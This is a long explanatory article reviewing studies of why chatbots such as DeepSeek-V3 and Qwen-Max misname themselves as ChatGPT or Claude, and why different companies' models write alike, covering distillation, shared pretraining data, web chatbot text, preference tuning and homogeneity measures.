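Spark, from the speech recognition company iFlytek, was one of two Chinese models that drew particular suspicion. In one exchange it appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and when a user asked for details of its API, it gave a link to OpenAI's developer site. People began to speculate that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. According to Li and colleagues, iFlytek denied this and attributed the resemblance to widely used training datasets, some of which contained OpenAI's links. When Li and colleagues later tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same introduction, giving its own name and iFlytek's. The company had evidently trained or programmed this answer into it, so the answer doesn't show what Spark had originally learned from ChatGPT.

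When asked what model it was, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, replied "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture", according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, says that the model also identified itself as ChatGPT in TechCrunch's own tests, and that it answered questions about DeepSeek's API with instructions for OpenAI's. Those instructions are weaker evidence than they seem, because DeepSeek built its API to accept requests in OpenAI's format.

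DeepSeek-V3 didn't always get its name wrong. It answered correctly when the prompt engineer Riley Goodside asked several models which version they were. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer then repeated the test eight times, and the model identified itself as GPT-4 in five of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeekSeek v3 the six million dollar model*, infers that DeepSeek had not trained the model specifically to answer this question, and that the error mostly reflects its data sources. Eight trials are too few to estimate the error rate well, since five wrong answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%. But because the answers varied, a single screenshot is weak evidence of how the model usually identifies itself, whichever name it shows.

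Observers disagreed about how much the DeepSeek case showed. *A new Chinese AI model calls itself ChatGPT. Here's why it's happening* (Danshyna, 2024) cites Mike Cook, a researcher at King's College London, who thought it was unclear how ChatGPT's answers had got into DeepSeek-V3's training data. DeepSeek could have bought them through the API, taken them from a public dataset or collected them with other web pages. The model would have produced much the same reply in each case.

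### Can a difference in style rule out copying?

Li and colleagues tried to find the cause by comparing how models write. They first asked 27 models 77 questions about their identity, often in a language other than the main one of the developer's country, and used another model to classify the replies. Seven models (26%) gave at least one confused answer. Wrong claims about who created the model made up 63% of the confusion they recorded.

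The figure of seven needs some care. Testing stopped at a model's first confused answer, so the count contains no information about how often each one erred. A model that went wrong in only 2% of its answers, independently each time, would have a

$$1 - 0.98^{77} \approx 79\%$$

chance of failing somewhere in 77 questions. The definition of confusion was also broad enough to include a vague or inaccurate self-description, so fewer than seven models may have named another company.

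To see whether the confused models were copies, Li and colleagues compared each with the model it had been mistaken for. They took questions from HC3, a dataset that pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and counted how often each model used nouns, verbs and other classes of words. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of word class $i$ in the two models' answers, the distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}.$$

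Two sizes of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart on this measure, while the models that misidentified themselves differed markedly from the models they had named. Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, or fabrications by the model, and did not result from one model reusing or replicating another.

The comparison is reasonable evidence against the crudest accusation, that a company had released somebody else's model under its own name. It's much weaker evidence against output distillation, because a developer may train on a mixture of ChatGPT's answers, human writing and text from other models, as the Koala team did, and that mixture may have a different proportion of nouns from ChatGPT's writing. A few hundred statements such as "I am ChatGPT" could also teach a model the wrong name while hardly affecting anything else it writes.

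The measure wasn't very stable either. DeepSeek's model and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, looked similar in one comparison but quite different when the researchers changed the questions. Li and colleagues also assumed that developers were acting in good faith and not secretly using other companies' APIs, which excludes one of the explanations they wanted to test.

"Hallucination" describes the error more than it explains it. When a model fabricates the answer "OpenAI", the word still comes from its training text, so an explanation has to cover how the word became so probable there.

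### Questions designed to get past the trained answer

A fixed introduction like Spark's can hide what a model learned earlier, so Lee and colleagues used adversarial prompts to get models to depart from the self-descriptions their developers had trained into them. They started with 25 questions about the model's developer, technology, partners and location, and added versions in other languages to make 50 prompts. A program embedded these prompts in other text, kept the combinations that produced contradictions and generated variations on them. They used GPT-4o-mini to check the replies against a list of facts about each model.

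Lee and colleagues' loose score counts any contradiction of the facts, while their strict score counts only replies in which a model falsely identifies itself as another known model or developer's product. The researchers checked samples from four of the models by hand and agreed with the judge on 96% to 100% of the replies it had marked as strict failures, but on only 78% to 90% of the loose ones. The strict score is therefore more reliable. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did worst of the eight models, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao-Pro almost never gave a suspicious reply.

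DeepSeek-V3 failed the strict test in 25% of attempts. But some of the adversarial prompts contained words related to identity, which a model could repeat. A third score excludes those prompts and counts only replies that introduce such words. DeepSeek-V3's rate on it was 7%. That leaves far fewer failures that can confidently be attributed to training, though the prompts may not have caused all the others, since the model might have given some of the same names anyway. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, had similar rates of 29% and 5%.

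### Why base models do worse

The most informative part of the study compares base models with the tuned versions that their developers released. These are the strict scores as a share of attempts:

| Model | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

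The tuned models did better than the base models in all five cases, and Qwen's errors practically disappeared. If the wrong names had come from fine-tuning data, the tuned models should have done worse. For these models, the wrong name was already available after pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly suppressed it. Lee and colleagues instead take the results to mean that base models are more heavily distilled than tuned ones. That is hard to accept if distillation means fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, because base models haven't been fine-tuned.

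Web text explains the pattern more easily. A base model has no trained identity, so when a prompt sets up a conversation with an AI assistant, the model continues it the way similar conversations in its training text tend to go. Many of those conversations involve ChatGPT. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model often called itself GPT, and Lee and colleagues suggest that base models pick up other models' outputs from public web pages. But developers can also add machine-written text to the pretraining data on purpose, and we can't tell from the scores whether it was included deliberately or by accident.

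The Llama results are a further reason to doubt that the base-model score measures copying. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the highest rate of wrong names among the base models, yet in the study's other test, its tuned version was the least similar to GPT-4o of all the models. A cleaner experiment, which the study did not include, would compare base models trained on web text from before and after ChatGPT's release. If the older ones rarely claimed to be an OpenAI chatbot under the same prompts, that would point to ChatGPT's presence on the web as the cause.

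### Similarity to GPT-4o

For the second test, Lee and colleagues compared models' answers with those of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompts came from ArenaHard (a set of difficult user requests), the mathematics dataset Numina, and ShareGPT. A language model compared each pair of answers on style, logical structure and content, and scored their overall similarity from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (almost identical).

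| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.14 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 |

The models that misnamed themselves most under adversarial questioning are in the lower half of this table, close to OpenAI's earlier version. Lee and colleagues see the agreement between the tests as support for both. But the scores from Llama to Qwen-Max differ by little more than half a point, and some of that difference must come from ability, because two correct solutions to a mathematics problem often contain the same steps. On the mathematics prompts alone, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 72B both scored 4.40, higher than the earlier GPT-4o at 4.31.

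To check that the score responds to copying, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its similarity score on ArenaHard rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. This mainly confirms that the score rises when a model is trained on the same answers it is compared with, whereas a real student model has usually been trained on answers to other questions.

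The smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions provided a better check, because their teacher is known. Their similarity to R1 on mathematics problems ranged from 3.24 to 3.78. The highest-scoring student, based on Llama 70B, scored 3.78 against R1 and 3.76 against OpenAI's o1-preview, so the measure barely distinguished its teacher from another company's model. R1 itself scored 4.68 against o1-preview, so the measure rated R1 as more similar to o1-preview than any of the students was to R1.

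These results count against the inference Li and colleagues drew from differences in writing. The students had certainly trained on R1's text, but their answers were only moderately similar to R1's. Li's group measured word classes and Lee's used a judge's ratings, so the numbers can't be compared directly, and the low style ratings may partly reflect how each model lays out its reasoning. With either measure, though, a model can learn a great deal from a teacher and still write differently from it.

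### The names in 2026

The problem has persisted in newer models, although the names they give have become more varied. In August 2026, *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with 12 handwritten prompts that raised the question of identity indirectly. Each prompt started ten conversations. If a model evaded the question, another model followed up to three times, more directly each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether the model had identified itself correctly, claimed a wrong identity outright, suggested a wrong one through a hedge or a fictional role, or given none at all.

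MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, Step-3.5-Flash in 66% and Kimi K2.5 in 61%. Including hedged and fictional claims raises MiniMax-M2.5's rate to 96%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 Fast were close to zero. Grok's result is a large change for xAI, whose chatbot cited OpenAI's policy in 2023. GPT-5.4 Nano has an advantage on such a test because guessing the best-known developer gives it the right answer.

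The rates could change abruptly between versions. Kimi's rate fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers improved their identity training, but say this needs confirmation. This seems likelier than a sudden change in teacher models, since the Qwen2.5 results had already shown how completely tuning can suppress a wrong name.

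Models that claimed another developer most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so ChatGPT is no longer the only default identity. Web pages now quote Claude and Gemini too, and developers may also train on their outputs, so either could explain the new names. Krishna and Jain describe their findings as correlative. No human annotators labelled the conversations, and a partial manual check found that the judge did not consistently separate direct from indirect claims. The judge's reference facts also placed MiniMax in Beijing instead of Shanghai, which may have caused a few mistaken verdicts.

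### How much a wrong name proves

A wrong name is evidence of deliberate copying only to the extent that copying makes it more likely than ordinary web text does. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after the reply} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{name} \mid \text{trained on the teacher's answers})}{P(\text{name} \mid \text{web text only})}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on ChatGPT's answers calls itself ChatGPT 30% of the time when asked certain questions, and a model trained only on web text does so 20% of the time. One such reply multiplies the odds that a model was trained on ChatGPT's answers by 1.5, so someone who thought this 50% likely should now think it 60% likely. Repeating the questions gives a more precise estimate of how often the model calls itself ChatGPT, but it doesn't settle why the rate is high, since weak identity training would raise it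 in both kinds of model.

When a model gives a less expected name and also imitates that chatbot's manner, the evidence that it trained on the chatbot's text is stronger. Qwen-Max referred to Claude in 32% of its strict failures. It declined to play a role and then described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", in nearly the same words that Claude used under similar prompts. Guessing the name of the most famous chatbot would not produce such replies, and the web in 2024 held far fewer quotations from Claude than from ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues conclude that Qwen-Max had absorbed Claude's safety training. The replies make it likely that Claude's text was in the training data, but they don't show whether Alibaba had generated it, bought it or collected it without noticing.

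A correct name is even weaker evidence that a model wasn't trained on a rival's outputs. Microsoft openly used GPT-generated text to build Phi-4, but under adversarial questioning the model usually named Microsoft as its developer or described a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI, which Lee and colleagues didn't count as an error. They infer that Microsoft deliberately curated the data about the model's identity. They also warn that developers can use further training to remove traces of distillation, and a company that wanted to hide those traces would have good reason to correct the name first.

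## What besides copying makes models sound alike?

A shared style, like a model calling itself by a rival's name, can have more than one cause. Developers pretrain their models on many of the same web pages, some of which now contain chatbot text, and then tune them toward similar goals with similar methods. Models could come to write alike even if no developer fine-tuned on a rival's answers. These causes overlap, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that weren't designed to separate them from such fine-tuning.

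### Common answers in base models

Different companies pretrain their models on many of the same pages, so the models should learn similar preferences for how to continue a sentence. For example, English speakers have long compared time to a river or a thief, and a model pretrained on their writing learns that both are likely ways to continue "Time is a". Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that homogeneity begins with such preferences and that tuning mostly brings them out.

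They first measured how much a model repeats itself at each stage of tuning. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of two model families: Olmo 3, which it pretrained from scratch, and Tulu 3, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Fortier and colleagues used the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a last stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Each version answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. Another model converted every answer into a vector $e_i$ representing its meaning, and the researchers averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers to the same request:

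$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}, \qquad n = 50.$$

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Requests that drew similar answers at one stage usually did so at the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Base models need special prompts to answer coherently, so they were left out of this comparison, and the table therefore doesn't measure how much of the similarity fine-tuning added. DPO also raised the Tulu models' score by 0.09 to 0.10, a sizeable change on this scale.

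They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model to find out whether fine-tuning creates convergence or reveals it. The training data combined 950 examples from LIMA's mostly human-written dataset with 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 concerned the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image likely to suggest an answer. The tuned model still most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope were more varied.

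Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of new answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. Training didn't make the model use food images it had never produced, such as time as a sandwich. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference the base model already has but can't introduce a new one.

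In one of their own tests, though, the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. A habit like ChatGPT's closing paragraph starting with "Overall" recurs in thousands of examples in a distillation dataset, so a model's failure to learn a single odd metaphor is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning can introduce a style.

The last experiment involved no tuning. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", base models produced a wide range of images. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the answers converged. These were the most common images and their shares:

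| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Base models from three developers most often use the same metaphors for doubt and language, and related ones for hope. This is good evidence that shared pretraining data produces shared clichés, but the most common metaphors also depended on the prompt. In one test, 82% of answers about time used a river when the prompt gave three well-known metaphors as examples, compared with only 27% when it gave three less conventional ones.

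When tuning makes models repeat themselves more, they become more alike only if they already favour the same answer. Suppose tuning raises each of a model's probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, so that $p'_i \propto p_i^4$. One model chooses a river, a thief or a third image with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another with 45%, 35% and 20%. They pick the same image 37% of the time before tuning and 65% after it. If the second model instead prefers the thief, with probabilities of 35%, 45% and 20%, agreement falls from 35% to 31%.

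By this logic, Olmo 3 should have kept its metaphor of time as a thief after tuning. Yet Fortier and colleagues print one answer about time from each of the twelve tuned versions, six of them versions of Olmo 3, and all twelve answers mention a river. They acknowledge that a model's favourites can change during tuning, and suggest that a base model has several, which different prompts or training data bring out. The river may also have come from the answers used for fine-tuning.

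### Who wrote the fine-tuning answers?

OpenAI's models wrote many of the answers used to train both families. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that the developers generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model such as GPT-4o had written it, and otherwise had GPT-4o write a new one. Of the 939,344 examples, 100,000 came from the GPT-4 part of WildChat. *Packing Analysis* (2024) describes how WildChat's makers gave people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in return for permission to collect their conversations. GPT-4o answered about 300,000 more prompts, most of them synthetic mathematics problems. Together, these two groups make up at least 43% of the answers, not counting other datasets built with OpenAI's models.

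The Tulu team excluded ShareGPT because people had posted those conversations without agreeing to their use in training, but it used WildChat, which also contains conversations with ChatGPT. The team also removed answers that mentioned models or their developers, so a model trained on the data could learn ChatGPT's style without learning its name.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar practice with a newer model. Its developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. They also put Tulu 3's fine-tuning data into a late phase of pretraining, so even the Olmo 3 base model was trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

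This weakens the argument from the tuning stages, because the similarity after supervised fine-tuning may partly come from the teacher. The Llama 3.1 experiment has less of this problem, since people wrote most of LIMA's answers. Some AI text could still have influenced the results, because Claude wrote the added metaphors and Meta's pretraining data included web pages from the year after ChatGPT's release. But human writing is the more likely source of the river and shadow images, since writers used them long before chatbots existed.

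The amount of narrowing seems to depend on the training answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared several lines of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 16 answers to each prompt from 15 tasks. The line built to reason step by step was trained on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning in supervised fine-tuning. The line for ordinary chat was trained on answers from several sources, including OpenAI's models, and was 38% below the base model after the same stage. The comparison isn't clean, because the developers started the chat line from the fine-tuned reasoning model, and the chat line then regained some of the variety that model had lost. By the end of tuning, the two lines had kept similar shares of the original variety, 38% and 34%.

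A third line skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. It kept 93% of the base model's variety, so further training doesn't always narrow a model much. But this line also learned little of an assistant's manner. A judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for the other two lines.

### Chatbot text on the web

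Pretraining can also accidentally expose a model to ChatGPT's writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much online text is AI-written. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. The snapshots dated from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English pages, then corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by using pages from before 2022, when very little text could have come from a language model.

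In August 2026, about 24% of web pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that, which implies about 11% at the start of 2025. In August 2026, the share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected, which include many small businesses and personal sites. It was also higher on English pages than on pages in other languages, and higher on .com sites than on government and university sites.

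The estimates measure the share of pages with AI text, which can differ from AI text's share of the words in a training set. They include pages where a chatbot only revised a person's text, and they cover all language models, not just ChatGPT. Developers also filter and reweight what they collect. Favouring well-connected sites would reduce the amount of AI text, while filtering for tidy prose might increase it.

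The effect of these pages on a new model's style is less certain than their number. Visokay and colleagues expect older models to shape the conventions of newer ones, but they measured only the web. Base models tend to call themselves ChatGPT, which suggests that the pages have some influence. If new models also pick up ChatGPT's phrasing this way, the result would look much like output distillation, but it would already appear in the base model, and only in models pretrained on recent text.

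### Does generation itself produce the style?

Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that models overuse certain features because of the way they generate text, not because of tuning. Thirteen models each wrote 1,000 texts from 15 essay prompts on subjects such as remote work and climate change. A program counted 24 features and compared their rates with those in a large mixed collection of documents. Compared with the collection, the models on average used "In conclusion" about 50 times as often, numbered lists about 19 times as often, and semicolons 3% as often.

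The first proposed mechanism is context shift. The collection contains code, stories, forum posts and much else, but the models wrote only essays. For any feature $f$,

$$\frac{P(f \mid \text{essay})}{P(f)} \leq \frac{1}{P(\text{essay})}.$$

If essays made up 2% of the collection and "In conclusion" occurred nowhere else, a model that wrote only essays would use the phrase 50 times as often as the collection, even if it wrote exactly like a human essayist. Context shift could therefore produce very large ratios without any distortion of style. The study didn't compare the models with people writing on the same topics, which would be necessary to find real overuse.

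Mahapatra's second mechanism is self-reinforcement. A heading or numbered item makes the following text more predictable and further headings or items more likely, so once a text uses this format, it tends to continue in it. This is plausible, but Mahapatra acknowledges that no experiment has verified the causal account.

The most striking figure, that headings appeared on average 169 times as often as in the baseline, is an artefact of the comparison. Nearly all of that average comes from one small model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, whose ratio is about 2,100. Mahapatra compared this model with Dolma, a collection that contains almost no Markdown headings. Against the Pile, the baseline for most of the other models, its ratio would be only about 2.6. The other twelve models average about 8.

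The claim that tuning plays no part is based on four pairs of base and tuned models. Average overuse rose by 138%, 174% and 1,194% in three pairs and fell by 14% in the fourth, but none of the changes was statistically significant. A test can easily miss a large effect when a few features dominate the average this heavily. Four pairs are also too few to establish a general pattern. Even if overuse had risen in all four, a simple test of direction would have given a p-value of 0.125.

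Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of tuning in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They gave base models and their tuned versions the same openings from human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles. They discarded continuations that differed in length from the human original by more than 20%, and screened out broken text from the base models. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations as AI-written, and 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The tuned models' text also had the least word-for-word overlap with a large collection of writing from before 2023.

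A base model given a human-written opening tends to continue in the same style, just as one given "Sure! Happy to help." tends to write like an assistant. The two experiments are therefore compatible. A base model can produce the assistant's style in the right context, and tuning makes that style the default. Neither experiment compared tuning on a teacher's answers with tuning on human ones, so they don't show how much of the default comes from the teacher's answers.

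Mahapatra's results for base models are perhaps more informative than the main claim. Pythia-410M, a small model pretrained on the Pile, used the 24 features at an average of 1.1 times their normal rate. A model of the same size that Mahapatra trained on part of the Pile averaged 0.63 times the normal rate and never used "delve into". The Llama 3.1 8B base model averaged 12 times the normal rate and used "delve into" 178 times as often as the Pile does. All three received the same prompts, so the process of generating text can't be the whole explanation.

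The Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT's release, while Llama 3.1's training text includes pages from after it. One would expect this result if chatbot text on the web had changed the base model's style. But Llama 3.1 8B is also about 20 times larger, and a small model may fail to recognise that a prompt calls for an essay. The figure of 178 is also rough, because "delve into" occurred only about 18 times in the Pile sample.

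### A shared taste for long answers

Preference tuning could also make models alike if their judges like the same things. Even a slight preference can have a large effect. DPO adjusts a model toward the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is a score that reflects the judgements, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose judges choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The scores then differ by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a model that was equally likely to give either answer would become about 58 times as likely to give the longer one. Actual training usually stops well short of this target, but it pushes in that direction. Two companies whose judges share a mild taste could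 therefore end up with very similar answers.

*Olmo 3* reports that language models serving as judges, including the GPT model in its own pipeline, tend to prefer longer answers. A bias toward length appeared even in pairs that no judge had compared. In each of these pairs, the developers labelled an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model "chosen" and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model "rejected". The larger model wrote longer answers, so training rewarded length along with quality.

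To counter this, the developers filtered the chat data so that the two answers in a pair differed by at most 100 tokens. The tuned model's answers became much shorter. Some mathematics scores fell, but in informal tests the developers nearly always preferred the shorter style. They had changed the preference data but not the fine-tuning answers, so the wordiness must have come at least partly from preference tuning. Judges' preference for long answers also doesn't necessarily reflect what people want to read.

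The evidence on lists and bold type is weaker. Fortier and colleagues noticed more formatting, such as bold type, in the final versions of their models than after supervised fine-tuning, but didn't isolate the cause. GPT-4.1 supplied some of the preferences and some of the training answers for Olmo 3, so both its choices between answers and its own writing could have influenced Olmo 3's style.

Written instructions to annotators may also make models sound alike, as OpenAssistant's request for polite, helpful and safe answers did. Companies selling assistants to the public probably ask for much the same, but many of their instructions are private, so we can't compare them closely.

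### Which resemblances need copying?

The causes would leave somewhat different traces:

| Cause | Resemblance it would produce | What would distinguish it from output distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pretraining data | Common images, clichés and factual wording | Base models trained on text from before ChatGPT already share it |
| Chatbot text on the web | An assistant's phrases, layout and name | Base models show it only if their web text is recent |
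| Narrowing during tuning | Repeated use of the likeliest answer | It also appears after tuning on varied human-written answers |
| Judges' taste | Length, and perhaps lists and bold type | It changes when the judges change and the teacher doesn't |
| Annotators' instructions | Politeness, caution and a consistent tone | It follows the guidelines in models that had no teacher |
| The kind of text requested | Headings and stock phrases of essays | People writing on the same topics show it too |

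Much of the general resemblance would probably have arisen without distillation. Companies were always likely to want polite, orderly assistants, and LIMA learned that style mostly from human answers. Judges that favour length can make such assistants wordy, and shared pretraining data can lead them to the same metaphors, such as time as a river. Distillation made these features cheaper and faster to produce, but finding them in two models is poor evidence that one was trained on the other's outputs.

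Copying explains arbitrary details better than the other causes do. Guidelines may ask for a summary, but there is no obvious reason for them to require "Overall" as its first word, and a judge who likes lists has no reason to favour one chatbot's way of introducing them. The other causes don't easily explain why a model would use many such details together, nearly as often as its teacher does. The most direct evidence for copying is that two identical Qwen2.5 models developed different styles after training on different teachers' answers. A general taste for helpfulness also wouldn't lead Qwen-Max to describe itself in Claude's words.

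Phrases like "delve into" become weaker evidence of deliberate distillation as they spread online. A developer who finds "delve into" throughout a rival's answers can't assume that the rival trained on ChatGPT's outputs on purpose, since the Llama 3.1 base model overused the phrase even before Meta tuned it into an assistant.

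## How alike is what today's models write?

Two answers can be alike in content (what they say) or in form (how they say it). For example, two models share content if both call time a river, and form if both end with a paragraph starting "Overall". Most studies of homogeneity, the similarity between answers to the same prompt, mainly measure content, so their results are easy to mistake for evidence about style.

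### Measuring content and form

Researchers usually measure how alike answers are in content by the distance between their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Fortier and colleagues used embeddings to find out how much a model repeats itself. They averaged the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the distance is one minus that similarity. Form has no single measure, so researchers compare the proportions of nouns, verbs and other word classes, the length of the answers, their headings and lists, or stock openings such as "Certainly!". Shared wording depends on both content and form, since answers that make the same points tend to use the same words.

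*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such measures match people's judgement. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers, with three ratings for each pair. They first rated overall similarity on a five-point scale, and a day later rated similarity of meaning and form separately. The overall ratings followed meaning most closely, but form still made a difference when pairs were equally close in meaning. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings of meaning at 0.42 and with the ratings of form at only 0.14, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

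Comparing answers sentence by sentence came closer to people's sense of meaning. For each of the $m$ sentences $a_i$ in one answer, this method finds the most similar sentence $b_j$ in the other, and then does the same in reverse for the other answer's $n$ sentences:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad \text{match} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

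The result correlated at 0.61 with the ratings of meaning, but with only 90 pairs, part of its lead over whole-answer embeddings could be chance. The best predictor of the ratings of form was whether both answers used a list or neither did (0.59), which has little effect on embeddings.

In one pair, both answers explained what a linear graph is (a set of points joined in a single line). The first was long, with headings, bold type and a conclusion, and the second was short and plain. They also contradicted each other, because the second described a closed loop. The pair's embedding similarity was 0.85, but the annotators gave it an average of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

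### The river of time

The best-known evidence that different companies' models give the same answers is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, with each model answering each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8.

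The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 among the 25 models the paper covers in detail. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a version of Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o. OpenAI's models and the Qwen models that Alibaba offers through its API tended to score higher than other models when paired with models from outside their own families. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or synthetic text as possible reasons, but didn't test them.

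Some answers also shared wording. Asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models, so the match is weak evidence that different companies' models write alike.

For the paper's main illustration, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the metaphors' embeddings in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

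In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They collected 750 metaphors about each of twelve topics, including time. A two-dimensional plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Clustering the full embeddings produced more than two groups for every topic, but the number ranged from 4 to 52 depending on the method and topic, so it's a poor guide to how many different ideas the answers contained.

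Counting the images themselves is more informative. Claude Fable 5 labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers used several images. Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 label 2,150 answers that the original researchers had collected from 43 models. Of these, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving.

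To summarise the variety, they calculated an effective number of images,

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of image $i$. Two equally common images would give 2. The newer models' answers gave 6.23, but that figure depends heavily on five models that sometimes offered a menu of metaphors. The 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor gave 1.86.

The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers are at least as uniform as it suggested, with one image dominating. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration, but they object that the example is also favourable, because time ranked between first and third of the twelve topics for how tightly the answers clustered, depending on the measure.

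### Alike compared with what?

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two relevant answers to the same question would score well above that, whoever wrote them.

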